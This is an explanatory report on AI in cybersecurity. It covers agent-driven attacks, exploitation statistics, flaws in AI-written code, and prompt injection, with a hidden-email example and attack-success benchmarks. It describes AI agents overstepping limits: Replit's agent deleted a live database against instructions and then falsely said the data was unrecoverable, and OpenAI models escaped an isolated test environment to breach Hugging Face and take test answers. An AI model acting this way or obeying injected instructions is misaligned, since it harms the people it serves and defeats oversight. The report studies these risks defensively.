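The agents ran on a free, open-source program for penetration testing. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it plans and carries out the attack with little further help. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* reports that the FBI issued an alert about the program on 13 November and that the developer took down the original copy. Removing the original can achieve little now, because other people have already made hundreds of modified copies.

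*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) links one operator of AI agents to attacks on more than a dozen organisations. The agents used stolen passwords, looked for storage that owners had left open to the public, and abused sign-up and password-reset pages. These methods made up much of what the agents tried, and they require no software flaw.

In one successful attack, AI agents used stolen credentials to get into a company's private code. The company's automated build system trusted changes to that code, so the agents used it to collect more passwords. They also took over an application's account, which had far more rights than the application needed, and then gained control of the whole group of machines the application ran on. A skilled human intruder could have exploited the same excessive trust, but the agents tried several routes at many organisations in parallel.

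These agents were easy to notice because they bombarded login pages and labelled their own activity with words such as "pentest". Wiz, where McCarthy and Ramati work, detected them with general rules that would also catch a human intruder. Blocking their network addresses did little to stop them, because the agents switched to a new one for almost every request.

On 16 November Google attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Such tools give up stealth for speed, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The software wrote and launched exploits without human involvement, but the flaws it attacked already had patches, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. In early December Amazon described an agent that tried to break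 into a decoy server in under 13 minutes with almost no human help (Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*).

McCarthy and Ramati call the growth in successful attacks "explosive". They count twenty related incidents disclosed in about three weeks, and Wiz received three times as many requests for emergency help as before. Wiz sells protection against these attacks, and neither figure shows how many of the victims would have suffered a break-in anyway. But the requests are a sign of real trouble, since companies do not usually ask for emergency help after a failed scan.

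### How often attackers exploit known flaws

Victims and security firms publicise striking cases, so a series of such cases is poor evidence that break-ins have become more common overall. VulnCheck's list of known exploited flaws is a better guide. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the list's figures with those of earlier years.

| Measure | Earlier figure | First half of 2026 |
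|---|---|---|
| CVEs exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | About 200 |
| Newly exploited flaws compared with new CVEs | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws already in use by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in those six months, 10% more than in the previous six, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. Early exploitation barely changed. Even if AI was helping attackers, their exploitation of new flaws did not keep pace with the number being published.

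Other lists show the same pattern. Cisco Talos (2026) reported that known exploited flaws grew by 13% in the year to the end of June, compared with 49% for all CVEs. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that the US government's list showed no rise. In the same article, Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said, "We just aren't seeing the numbers to back up the doom and gloom prophets."

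Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate of 1.4% for all flaws. Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are not inherently more likely to attract attackers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1.4% includes newly exploited flaws from earlier years, which attackers have had longer to use. Talos found that 46% of this year's known exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier. If the same were true of VulnCheck's list, attackers would have exploited only about 0.8% of the flaws published in the half-year. At that rate, about 8 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws would have been exploited, rather than 14. Whether AI-found flaws are more dangerous remains an open question, because the two lists differ, some of the AI-found flaws may be older, and 14 is a small number.

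More importantly, the 1.3% covers only flaws that researchers found with AI and then reported, so it leaves out flaws that attackers find with AI and don't report. The PaperCut attacker used AI on flaws that were already public, and those would count toward the figure only if AI had also helped to discover them.

Even the full list would not show the scale of the PaperCut campaign, because it counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one server or 440. AI could multiply the number of victims per flaw while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The steady figures are good evidence against a flood of newly exploited flaws in early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the number of break-ins. They also end in June, before the PaperCut, PHP and autumn campaigns.

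Garrity adds that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the count for early 2026 will rise. The count also depends on who is looking for exploitation. A third of the newly listed flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in add-ons for WordPress, which several specialist firms monitor closely.

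### Days or hours

VulnCheck's median of 80 days seems to contradict other firms, which say attackers need only hours. According to Carrier Management, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future said the average time to exploit a flaw was 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 the year before.

Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each firm counts. Suppose attackers first exploit ten flaws after 0, 0, 1, 1, 60, 100, 200, 400, 900 and 2,000 days. The median for all ten is 80 days, but a firm that studied only the four exploited within a day would correctly report a median of 12 hours.

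An average of 24 hours can hardly include many slow cases. If attackers used 99 flaws on the day of publication and one flaw 100 days later, the average would already be 24 hours. Recorded Future's figure must therefore describe flaws that attackers exploited quickly, or measure something other than the time from publication to first use, such as the time needed to build an exploit.

Firms that respond to break-ins also tend to see the fast cases, because attackers immediately target famous flaws in widely used software and hit many victims. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q4 2025* found that attackers exploited React2Shell and a flaw in Oracle's business software at around the time each became public. The measured speed also depends on what counts as exploitation, since an attempt on a decoy comes earlier than a confirmed break-in at a company.

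The fall from 120 to 80 days is harder to interpret. The share of exploited flaws that were already under attack on publication day went down, and the number exploited within a month hardly changed, so an increase in early attacks cannot explain the fall. Attackers may have reached the less urgent flaws sooner, perhaps with help from AI. It may also be that fewer very old flaws were added to the list, or that observers noticed attacks earlier.

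Owners of systems with a famous flaw should expect attacks within hours, although most flaws are exploited much later or never. Many owners are too slow to repair even the flaws that are exploited later. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* reports a median repair time of 146 days for flaws on its high-priority list, compared with 122 days for all others.

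## Software written by AI

While owners struggle to patch old flaws, programmers are adding new ones, and AI now writes much of the new code. At organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, it writes roughly half, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). How many flaws this adds depends on three quantities:

new flaws = (amount of code × flaws per unit of code) − flaws caught in review

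Suppose a company writes a million lines of code a year with one security flaw per 1,000 lines, or 1,000 flaws in all. It then adopts an AI tool that halves the number of flaws per line, and the company's output triples. Its three million lines now contain 1,500 flaws, even though there are fewer per line. To keep the total at 1,000, the tool would have to cut flaws per line to a third of the original rate.

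Limited review time can widen the difference. If the company's reviewers caught 600 of the original 1,000 flaws, 400 reached customers. If they still have time to catch only 600 of the 1,500 flaws, 900 now reach customers, more than twice as many as before.

### Whether newer models write safer code

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) cites one of the first studies of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, which found flaws in about 40% of 1,689 programs. Models have changed so much since then that the figure is mainly of historical interest.

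Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared successive models from seven developers, 32 in all. They gave each model 119 short programming tasks in which a careless solution would be insecure. The instructions did not mention security. Each model tried each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit the expected weakness.

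Every developer's newest models wrote more code that worked and withstood the attack than its models from two releases earlier. However, between 13% and 28% of all attempts by the newest flagship models still produced code that worked but was insecure.

Counting working but insecure programs as a share of all attempts can hide progress. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from early 2024, wrote working code in 69% of attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, did so in 94%. The share of all attempts that worked but were insecure fell only slightly, from about 31% to 28%. Developers rarely release code that doesn't work, so the share of working programs that are insecure matters more. That share fell from about 44% to 30%.

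OpenAI's flagship models improved more. The share of attempts that produced working but insecure code fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the entire drop had occurred by GPT-5 in August 2025. Smaller, cheaper models were usually no more secure than the flagship.

Some newer models also make mistakes that older ones avoided. In one task, a program has to search a text for a term that the user supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write more sophisticated code that treats the term as a regular expression, which is a pattern written in a compact notation. This makes the code vulnerable, because a malicious pattern can keep the computer busy for a very long time.

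Almost every model fails to prevent log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's activity log by submitting text with line breaks that the program doesn't remove. Veracode found the same weakness. Models passed only 12% of its log injection tests, compared with 87% of its tests on the choice of cryptographic methods.

A few new AI models have pulled ahead in security tests by Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, but many have not. Of the 11 new models, the best, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tests, while six passed between 50% and 53%. Veracode reports that security has stalled, because the average pass rate is 56%, compared with 55% in its first report. But that average covers more than 100 models tested over four years, so 11 new ones could hardly change it, and their own scores are better evidence of recent progress.

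### Larger tasks

Short functions are easier to test than real projects, where the security of new code often depends on code elsewhere. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested AI agents on 186 features from open-source projects that averaged 236,000 lines of code. Human programmers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked the agents to write it again, without mentioning the vulnerability. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure.

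The researchers chose only features that people had first implemented insecurely, so those human attempts would have scored zero for security. The results therefore do not show that AI writes worse code than people.

Endor Labs, a company that sells security software for coding agents, extended the test to 200 tasks and keeps adding models. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) with later results from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026). All six models ran in the same coding tool, Claude Code.

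| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the models became much better at writing working code, but that code was no safer. Later models wrote safer code, but this improvement stopped with Fable 5.1, which solved more tasks than Opus 5 but had about the same share of insecure code among its working solutions.

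Small differences in the table mean little, because the coding tool also affects the score. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that in another tool, Cursor, Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 29% of the tasks. Newer models may also have seen some of the public fixes during training, which would make them look safer than they are on unfamiliar code.

Even if the improvement is real, companies could cancel it by producing more code. The insecure share of working code fell by about a third over the whole table, from 86% to 57%. A company that produced 50% more working code of this kind would therefore have about as many insecure pieces as before.

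### Comparison with human code

Whether AI adds flaws overall also depends on what people would have written instead. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions written by human programmers with versions that AI models wrote from each function's description, using static analysis to look for flaws in both.

In Python, the search flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 8.0% of those by OpenAI's model. AI also did worse in Java. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, the human code had more of the severe findings. The AI functions were about half as long, so comparing by line would make AI look much worse in Python. Comparing by function is fairer because both versions were meant to do the same job.

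Most of the models in this comparison are now old. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the most error-prone tasks, and the search flagged about a third of its solutions. The problem therefore persists, but because these tasks were unusually difficult, the result cannot be used to estimate how often the model makes such mistakes in ordinary work.

Static analysis can also miss most of the weaknesses it is meant to detect. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that in one set of Copilot programs, an automated search found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while human inspectors found it in 74%. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) found no recognised weakness in 87.9% of the AI-written files they collected from GitHub. However, they relied on automated detection, which may have missed many weaknesses, and had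 no human code for comparison.

Studies of real vulnerabilities avoid some of these problems. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) traced each flaw to its source and found that people had introduced more than 75% of those in its sample. This does not show that AI writes safer code, because people may also have written most of the code. If AI had written 10% of the code and introduced 20% of the flaws, it would have introduced more than twice as many flaws as people for the same amount of code.

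Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks CVEs that originated in AI-written code. By late March 2026, it listed 78, found in a search of 46,831 security advisories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that disclosures of such CVEs rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

These counts are far too low, because AI often leaves no trace in the finished code. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. AI seems to have written much of OpenClaw, but the team could confirm AI's involvement in only about 20 of them. In *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, The Register reports Zhao's estimate that the true total was probably five to ten times the number detected. Even ten times 78 would be less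 than 2% of the advisories searched, so in early 2026 AI-written code was still a small source of known flaws. It may be a larger source of unknown flaws, since the code is new and fewer people have examined it.

### More code and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had ordered staff to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the typical request also became larger. The researchers estimate that individual developers' use of AI accounts for an increase of about 50%, and they cannot tell how much of the rest is due to AI.

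The company's code grew faster than its number of reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Total pull requests roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review as before. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

Developers did not revert, or undo, a larger share of the changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about security. People revert a change when they notice that it has broken something, and a security flaw usually breaks nothing until an attacker finds it. The FFmpeg flaw went unnoticed for 16 years. When someone does find such a flaw, developers usually patch it and keep the feature, which doesn't count as a revert.

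Haynes describes a flaw that ordinary tests would also miss. The compiler for Vyper, a programming language, has to copy a list of data before it records the list's new length. If a programmer swaps those two steps, the programs the compiler produces can write outside the memory set aside for the list. The compiler still passes every functional test in the project, so nobody would have a reason to revert the change.

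Code review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for AI-assisted code and 54% for other code. The additional AI code may therefore be taking reviewers' attention away from human-written code as well.

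However, much of the additional code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases. The number of new apps grew in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

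The 17-fold increase greatly overstates the growth in danger, because a flaw in a program that nobody runs does little harm. The 30% figure probably understates it, because a release can contain much more code than it used to. Neither figure covers software that companies write for their own use, which attackers can also reach if it is connected to the internet.

### Invented packages

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that a developer installs by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If a model recommends the same nonexistent package often enough, an attacker can register its name, upload malicious code and wait for developers to install it.

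AI models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli", which nobody had registered. As a test, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, uploaded a harmless, empty package under that name, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had put the command to install it in the public instructions for one of its projects.

The 2024 case shows that the method could reach a large company, but no attacker was involved. The mistake was also easy to make, because a real tool has the same name as Lanyado's package but comes in a package with a different name. Some of the people who installed Lanyado's package may therefore have guessed the name themselves.

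Newer coding agents can check that a package exists before installing it, which catches names that nobody has registered. This check does not help once an attacker has registered the name. A company can protect itself better by letting developers and agents install only packages from an approved list.

### Applications whose builders cannot check them

In "vibe coding", a person describes an application in ordinary language, an AI tool writes the code, and humans inspect little or none of it. People who have never programmed can build a working website this way. They can see whether its buttons work, but they usually can't tell whether strangers can read its database.

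In 2025 staff at Replit, which makes an AI tool for building applications, examined 1,645 applications built with a rival tool, Lovable, and found that 170 let outsiders read information such as users' names, email addresses and financial details. The page in a visitor's browser sent requests straight to the database, which was supposed to apply rules about whose records each visitor could see. In these applications the rules were missing or wrong, so anyone who altered the request could read other people's records. The owner saw only the correct records, so the application seemed to work properly.

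Replit had a commercial reason to look for faults in Lovable's product, but the flaw was real and affected about one application in ten. Experienced developers would know to check the database rules, although they sometimes forget too.

Schneier on Security points out that software made for one person or organisation is harder to attack in one respect, because outsiders usually cannot obtain and study its code. If the owner soon deletes the program, its flaws disappear too. Neither protection would have helped users of the Lovable applications, which were on the public internet, where an attacker could test them without seeing the code.

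### AI as a reviewer of new code

The models that found old flaws in Firefox and FFmpeg can also look for flaws in new code. A flaw caught before release needs no CVE, patch or update by thousands of owners, which is why Schneier on Security expects AI to favour defenders in new software. It is hard to tell how much AI review has achieved so far. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools reviewed most changes by the end of the study, but the researchers did not measure how many security flaws the tools caught or missed.

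AI review would save a lot of money if it worked reliably. In Haynes's test, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure, for $672 in computing costs. Having people review all 156 to find the secure ones would cost $7,800, at half an hour per patch and $100 an hour. But a reviewing model may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, such as log injection, unless someone asks it to look for them.

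Giving a model security guidance before it writes code is the remedy that comes closest to having a measured effect. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) had a model build 28 web applications, first without guidance and then with relevant security requirements. The number of working applications fell from 26 to 21, while the share of them that were secure rose from 65% to 86%. As a result, the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18, and it fell slightly in two further runs with a coding agent. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents hints about likely flaws, the code also became more secure, but the share that worked fell by 7 percentage points.

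Rewriting has risks too. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* found that code could become less secure as a model repeatedly revised it.

Changing the packages that models use may improve the security of their code more than changing their instructions. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether programs properly check the digital signature on a login token, the piece of data that shows who a user is. Among working programs, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python, although the same models wrote both. The Python package requires the programmer to state which signature method to accept before it will read a token, so almost every model stated one.

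## AI agents with access to company systems

Companies now let AI agents read email, look up customers, make purchases and change server settings. An agent needs an account and permission to act for each of these jobs, so an outsider who can get it to read their text may be able to use its permissions without stealing a password. Even a website with a carefully written login check can therefore leak data if an agent inside the company can read that data and an outsider can influence the agent.

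Agents also have the same kinds of flaws as other software. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers have exploited flaws in agents, workflow tools and the gateways that connect companies to AI models. Owners can patch these flaws, but no patch yet makes an agent reliably ignore instructions from strangers.

### Prompt injection

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The software that runs the agent fetches the messages and combines them with the manager's request into one text. One message, from a stranger, contains a routine question about prices, followed by a line in white letters on a white background that asks the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

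The manager cannot see the line, but the model reads it like any other. If the model treats the line as part of its task, it calls the email tool. The tool checks only that the agent's account is allowed to send email, and it is, so the messages leave the company. The manager receives a summary that looks normal.

This is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI system will process. The example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which points out that the attacker doesn't need to target a particular victim. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and it can work on any agent that follows the hidden instructions.

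The programmer Simon Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on language models. An attack on a chatbot with no tools can only produce a bad answer, but the harm grows as the application lets the model read and do more.

Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type a database command into a website's search box, and poorly written websites would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation, because the manager's request and the stranger's email arrive as one sequence of words. A developer can label the email as untrusted, but the label is itself part of that text, and training only makes the model more likely to follow the label.

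The underlying problem, outsiders misusing a trusted program, is older still. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics and the system kept its billing records. A user without permission to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used its own authority on behalf of a user who lacked it.

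Hardy's compiler accepted a few fixed options, so a programmer could check each one. An AI agent accepts requests in any wording and can combine its tools in ways that nobody listed beforehand, which makes the same mistake much harder to rule out.

### How often the attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, worked with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes to build a benchmark for prompt injection. It has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unwanted payment. Gray Swan took about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models.

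The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, for three of Anthropic's models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set of attacks. Small differences between companies mean little because some models ran with extra safeguards and others may not have.

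How often attacks succeed also depends on how they reach the agent. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the agent operated a computer through its screen, where the success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding. Agents also spend much of their time reading outside content, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded when typed directly into a chat but did so more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

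Testing with a fixed list of attacks makes newer models look more secure than they are, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Gray Swan therefore also trains an automated attacker that learns from its results. In the latest version of this test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which are filters that check incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

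| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 34% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 18% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 16% | 35 of 40 |

These rates are far higher than a company should expect in practice. Gray Swan trained and tested the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, whereas a criminal rarely knows how a company has set up its agent. But a criminal can buy or rent many of the same products and practise on them, so the benchmark's 0.1% probably understates the risk from a determined attacker.

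Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test occurred when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic uses a separate filter to catch requests that look like hacking and send them to Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests were sent there. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The filter may have removed the hardest cases, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them all. Still, a filter meant to stop people from using the model to hack seems to have made the product more vulnerable to these attacks.

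Layered defences worked better in web browsing. Anthropic made ten attack attempts in each of 110 browsing scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on both the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. However, the attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the filters.

### Repeated attempts and wide use

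If one attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance rises quickly with the number of attempts:

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
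| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing. To keep the chance that any of them succeeds below 5%, a company would need an agent that fails at most about once in 20,000 attacks.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of the next, which is only roughly true. For Claude Opus 5, the benchmark's 0.4% success rate for a single attempt gives a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, a little above the measured 4.8%. The formula is much less accurate over long series. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen and a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. In the test, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded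 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The formula overestimates the risk because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of a company's agents follow a hidden instruction 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average chance is 5%, so the formula gives a chance of more than 99.9% that at least one of 200 attempts on a randomly chosen agent will succeed. The true chance is about 50%, because half the agents are immune. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

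Wide use gives attackers more agents to try. If an attacker sends one email to each of a million agents and 0.1% follow its instructions, the attacker gains control of about 1,000. If agents become ten times more resistant but ten times as many are in use, that number stays the same. Spreading the emails across many companies also makes the attack harder to notice, because a company that might investigate 1,000 suspicious emails probably won't investigate one.

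### Whether more capable models resist better

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are more capable than the ones they replaced and more resistant to attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark, but capability does not seem to be the main cause of the resistance. Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 91% against Opus 5, a larger model. Sonnet 5 also did better in web browsing without safeguards. Opus 5 did better when the models operated a computer through its screen, with attacks succeeding 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Sonnet 5.

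In June Anthropic reported similarly mixed results for Claude Mythos 5. The model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in tests of coding and computer use it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Training aimed at the problem probably matters more. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to invent prompt injections, then trains its models to ignore them while still finishing the legitimate task. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of injections that succeeded fell from 3.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate over 15 attempts fell only about threefold. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from Astra's training against OpenAI's kind of attacker.

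A capable AI model can also do more damage after an attack succeeds, because it can carry out longer and more difficult instructions. The damage grows further if the AI's owner has trusted it with more authority, as in Choi's model of a firm's deployment decision.

### Permissions and least privilege

A company can limit the damage without making the model more resistant by giving the agent only the access it needs, a rule known as least privilege. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them. Without permission to send, it cannot carry out the stranger's hidden instruction even if the model tries to. If an agent does have to send messages, the company could let it write only to colleagues, or require a person to approve each message that goes outside the company.

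Most firms do not seem to apply the rule consistently. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. In the survey, 79% said agents create access routes that are hard to monitor, and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently.

The organisations in the survey judged themselves, and "more than necessary" could mean anything from one unused access right to full control of the network. A firm that has carefully checked its agents' access may be more likely to report an excess than one that has never checked. Many human employees also have more access than they need, so the survey does not show that firms are more careless with agents than with people.

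Choi also cites IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, in which 97% of the organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, and 13% of them, or roughly 80, reported one involving AI models or applications. The 97% figure also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the controls help. They would look very valuable if only 50% of organisations with no such incident lacked them, but would make little difference if 95% did.

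It is hard to list all the access rights an AI agent needs. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its owner can work out its rights once, but staff may ask an agent for something new every day. If the agent has too few rights, it fails at tasks and users notice right away, whereas excess rights cause no visible problem until something goes wrong. Managers therefore have a steady incentive to grant more.

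Some older systems can grant access to a whole mailbox or database but not to part of it, so an agent can end up with more access than its task needs. Firms also save time by letting an agent use an employee's account, which may have access rights left over from ten years and several jobs. Asking a person to approve each action helps only while the person reads the requests, and someone who has approved 200 harmless ones in a day may not look closely at the next.

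AI agents can also grant excessive permissions themselves. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and found that the model sometimes gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed, or used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI describes this as very rare, but permissions usually remain until somebody removes them, so even rare mistakes accumulate.

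### Damage without an attacker

An agent with too much access can cause harm even when nobody is trying to misuse it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating its agent's development databases from live ones.

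The separation applies the principle of least privilege. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if the agent ignores an instruction like Lemkin's.

OpenAI has measured how often its models make mistakes of this kind in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. In some runs, it also gave the models a policy listing the actions that required asking the user first.

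| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the rates for ordinary work should be much lower, and the comparison between columns is more useful than the rates themselves. A written policy more than halved the older model's failures, and the newer model did better without the policy than the older one did with it. However, the policy did not reduce data leaks for Astra. A user can recognise an unwanted purchase when the agent asks about it, but the agent may leak data in a step it does not treat as risky enough to ask about.

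#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They escaped, entered Hugging Face's systems and took solutions to the test from its production database. OpenAI found that they had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

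Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack and accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, advised users to replace theirs as a precaution and informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

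The known loss of data was small. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in its reconstruction, and the only customer-facing data they compromised was in five datasets with solutions to hacking tests. Most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated destructive commands to the cloud service.

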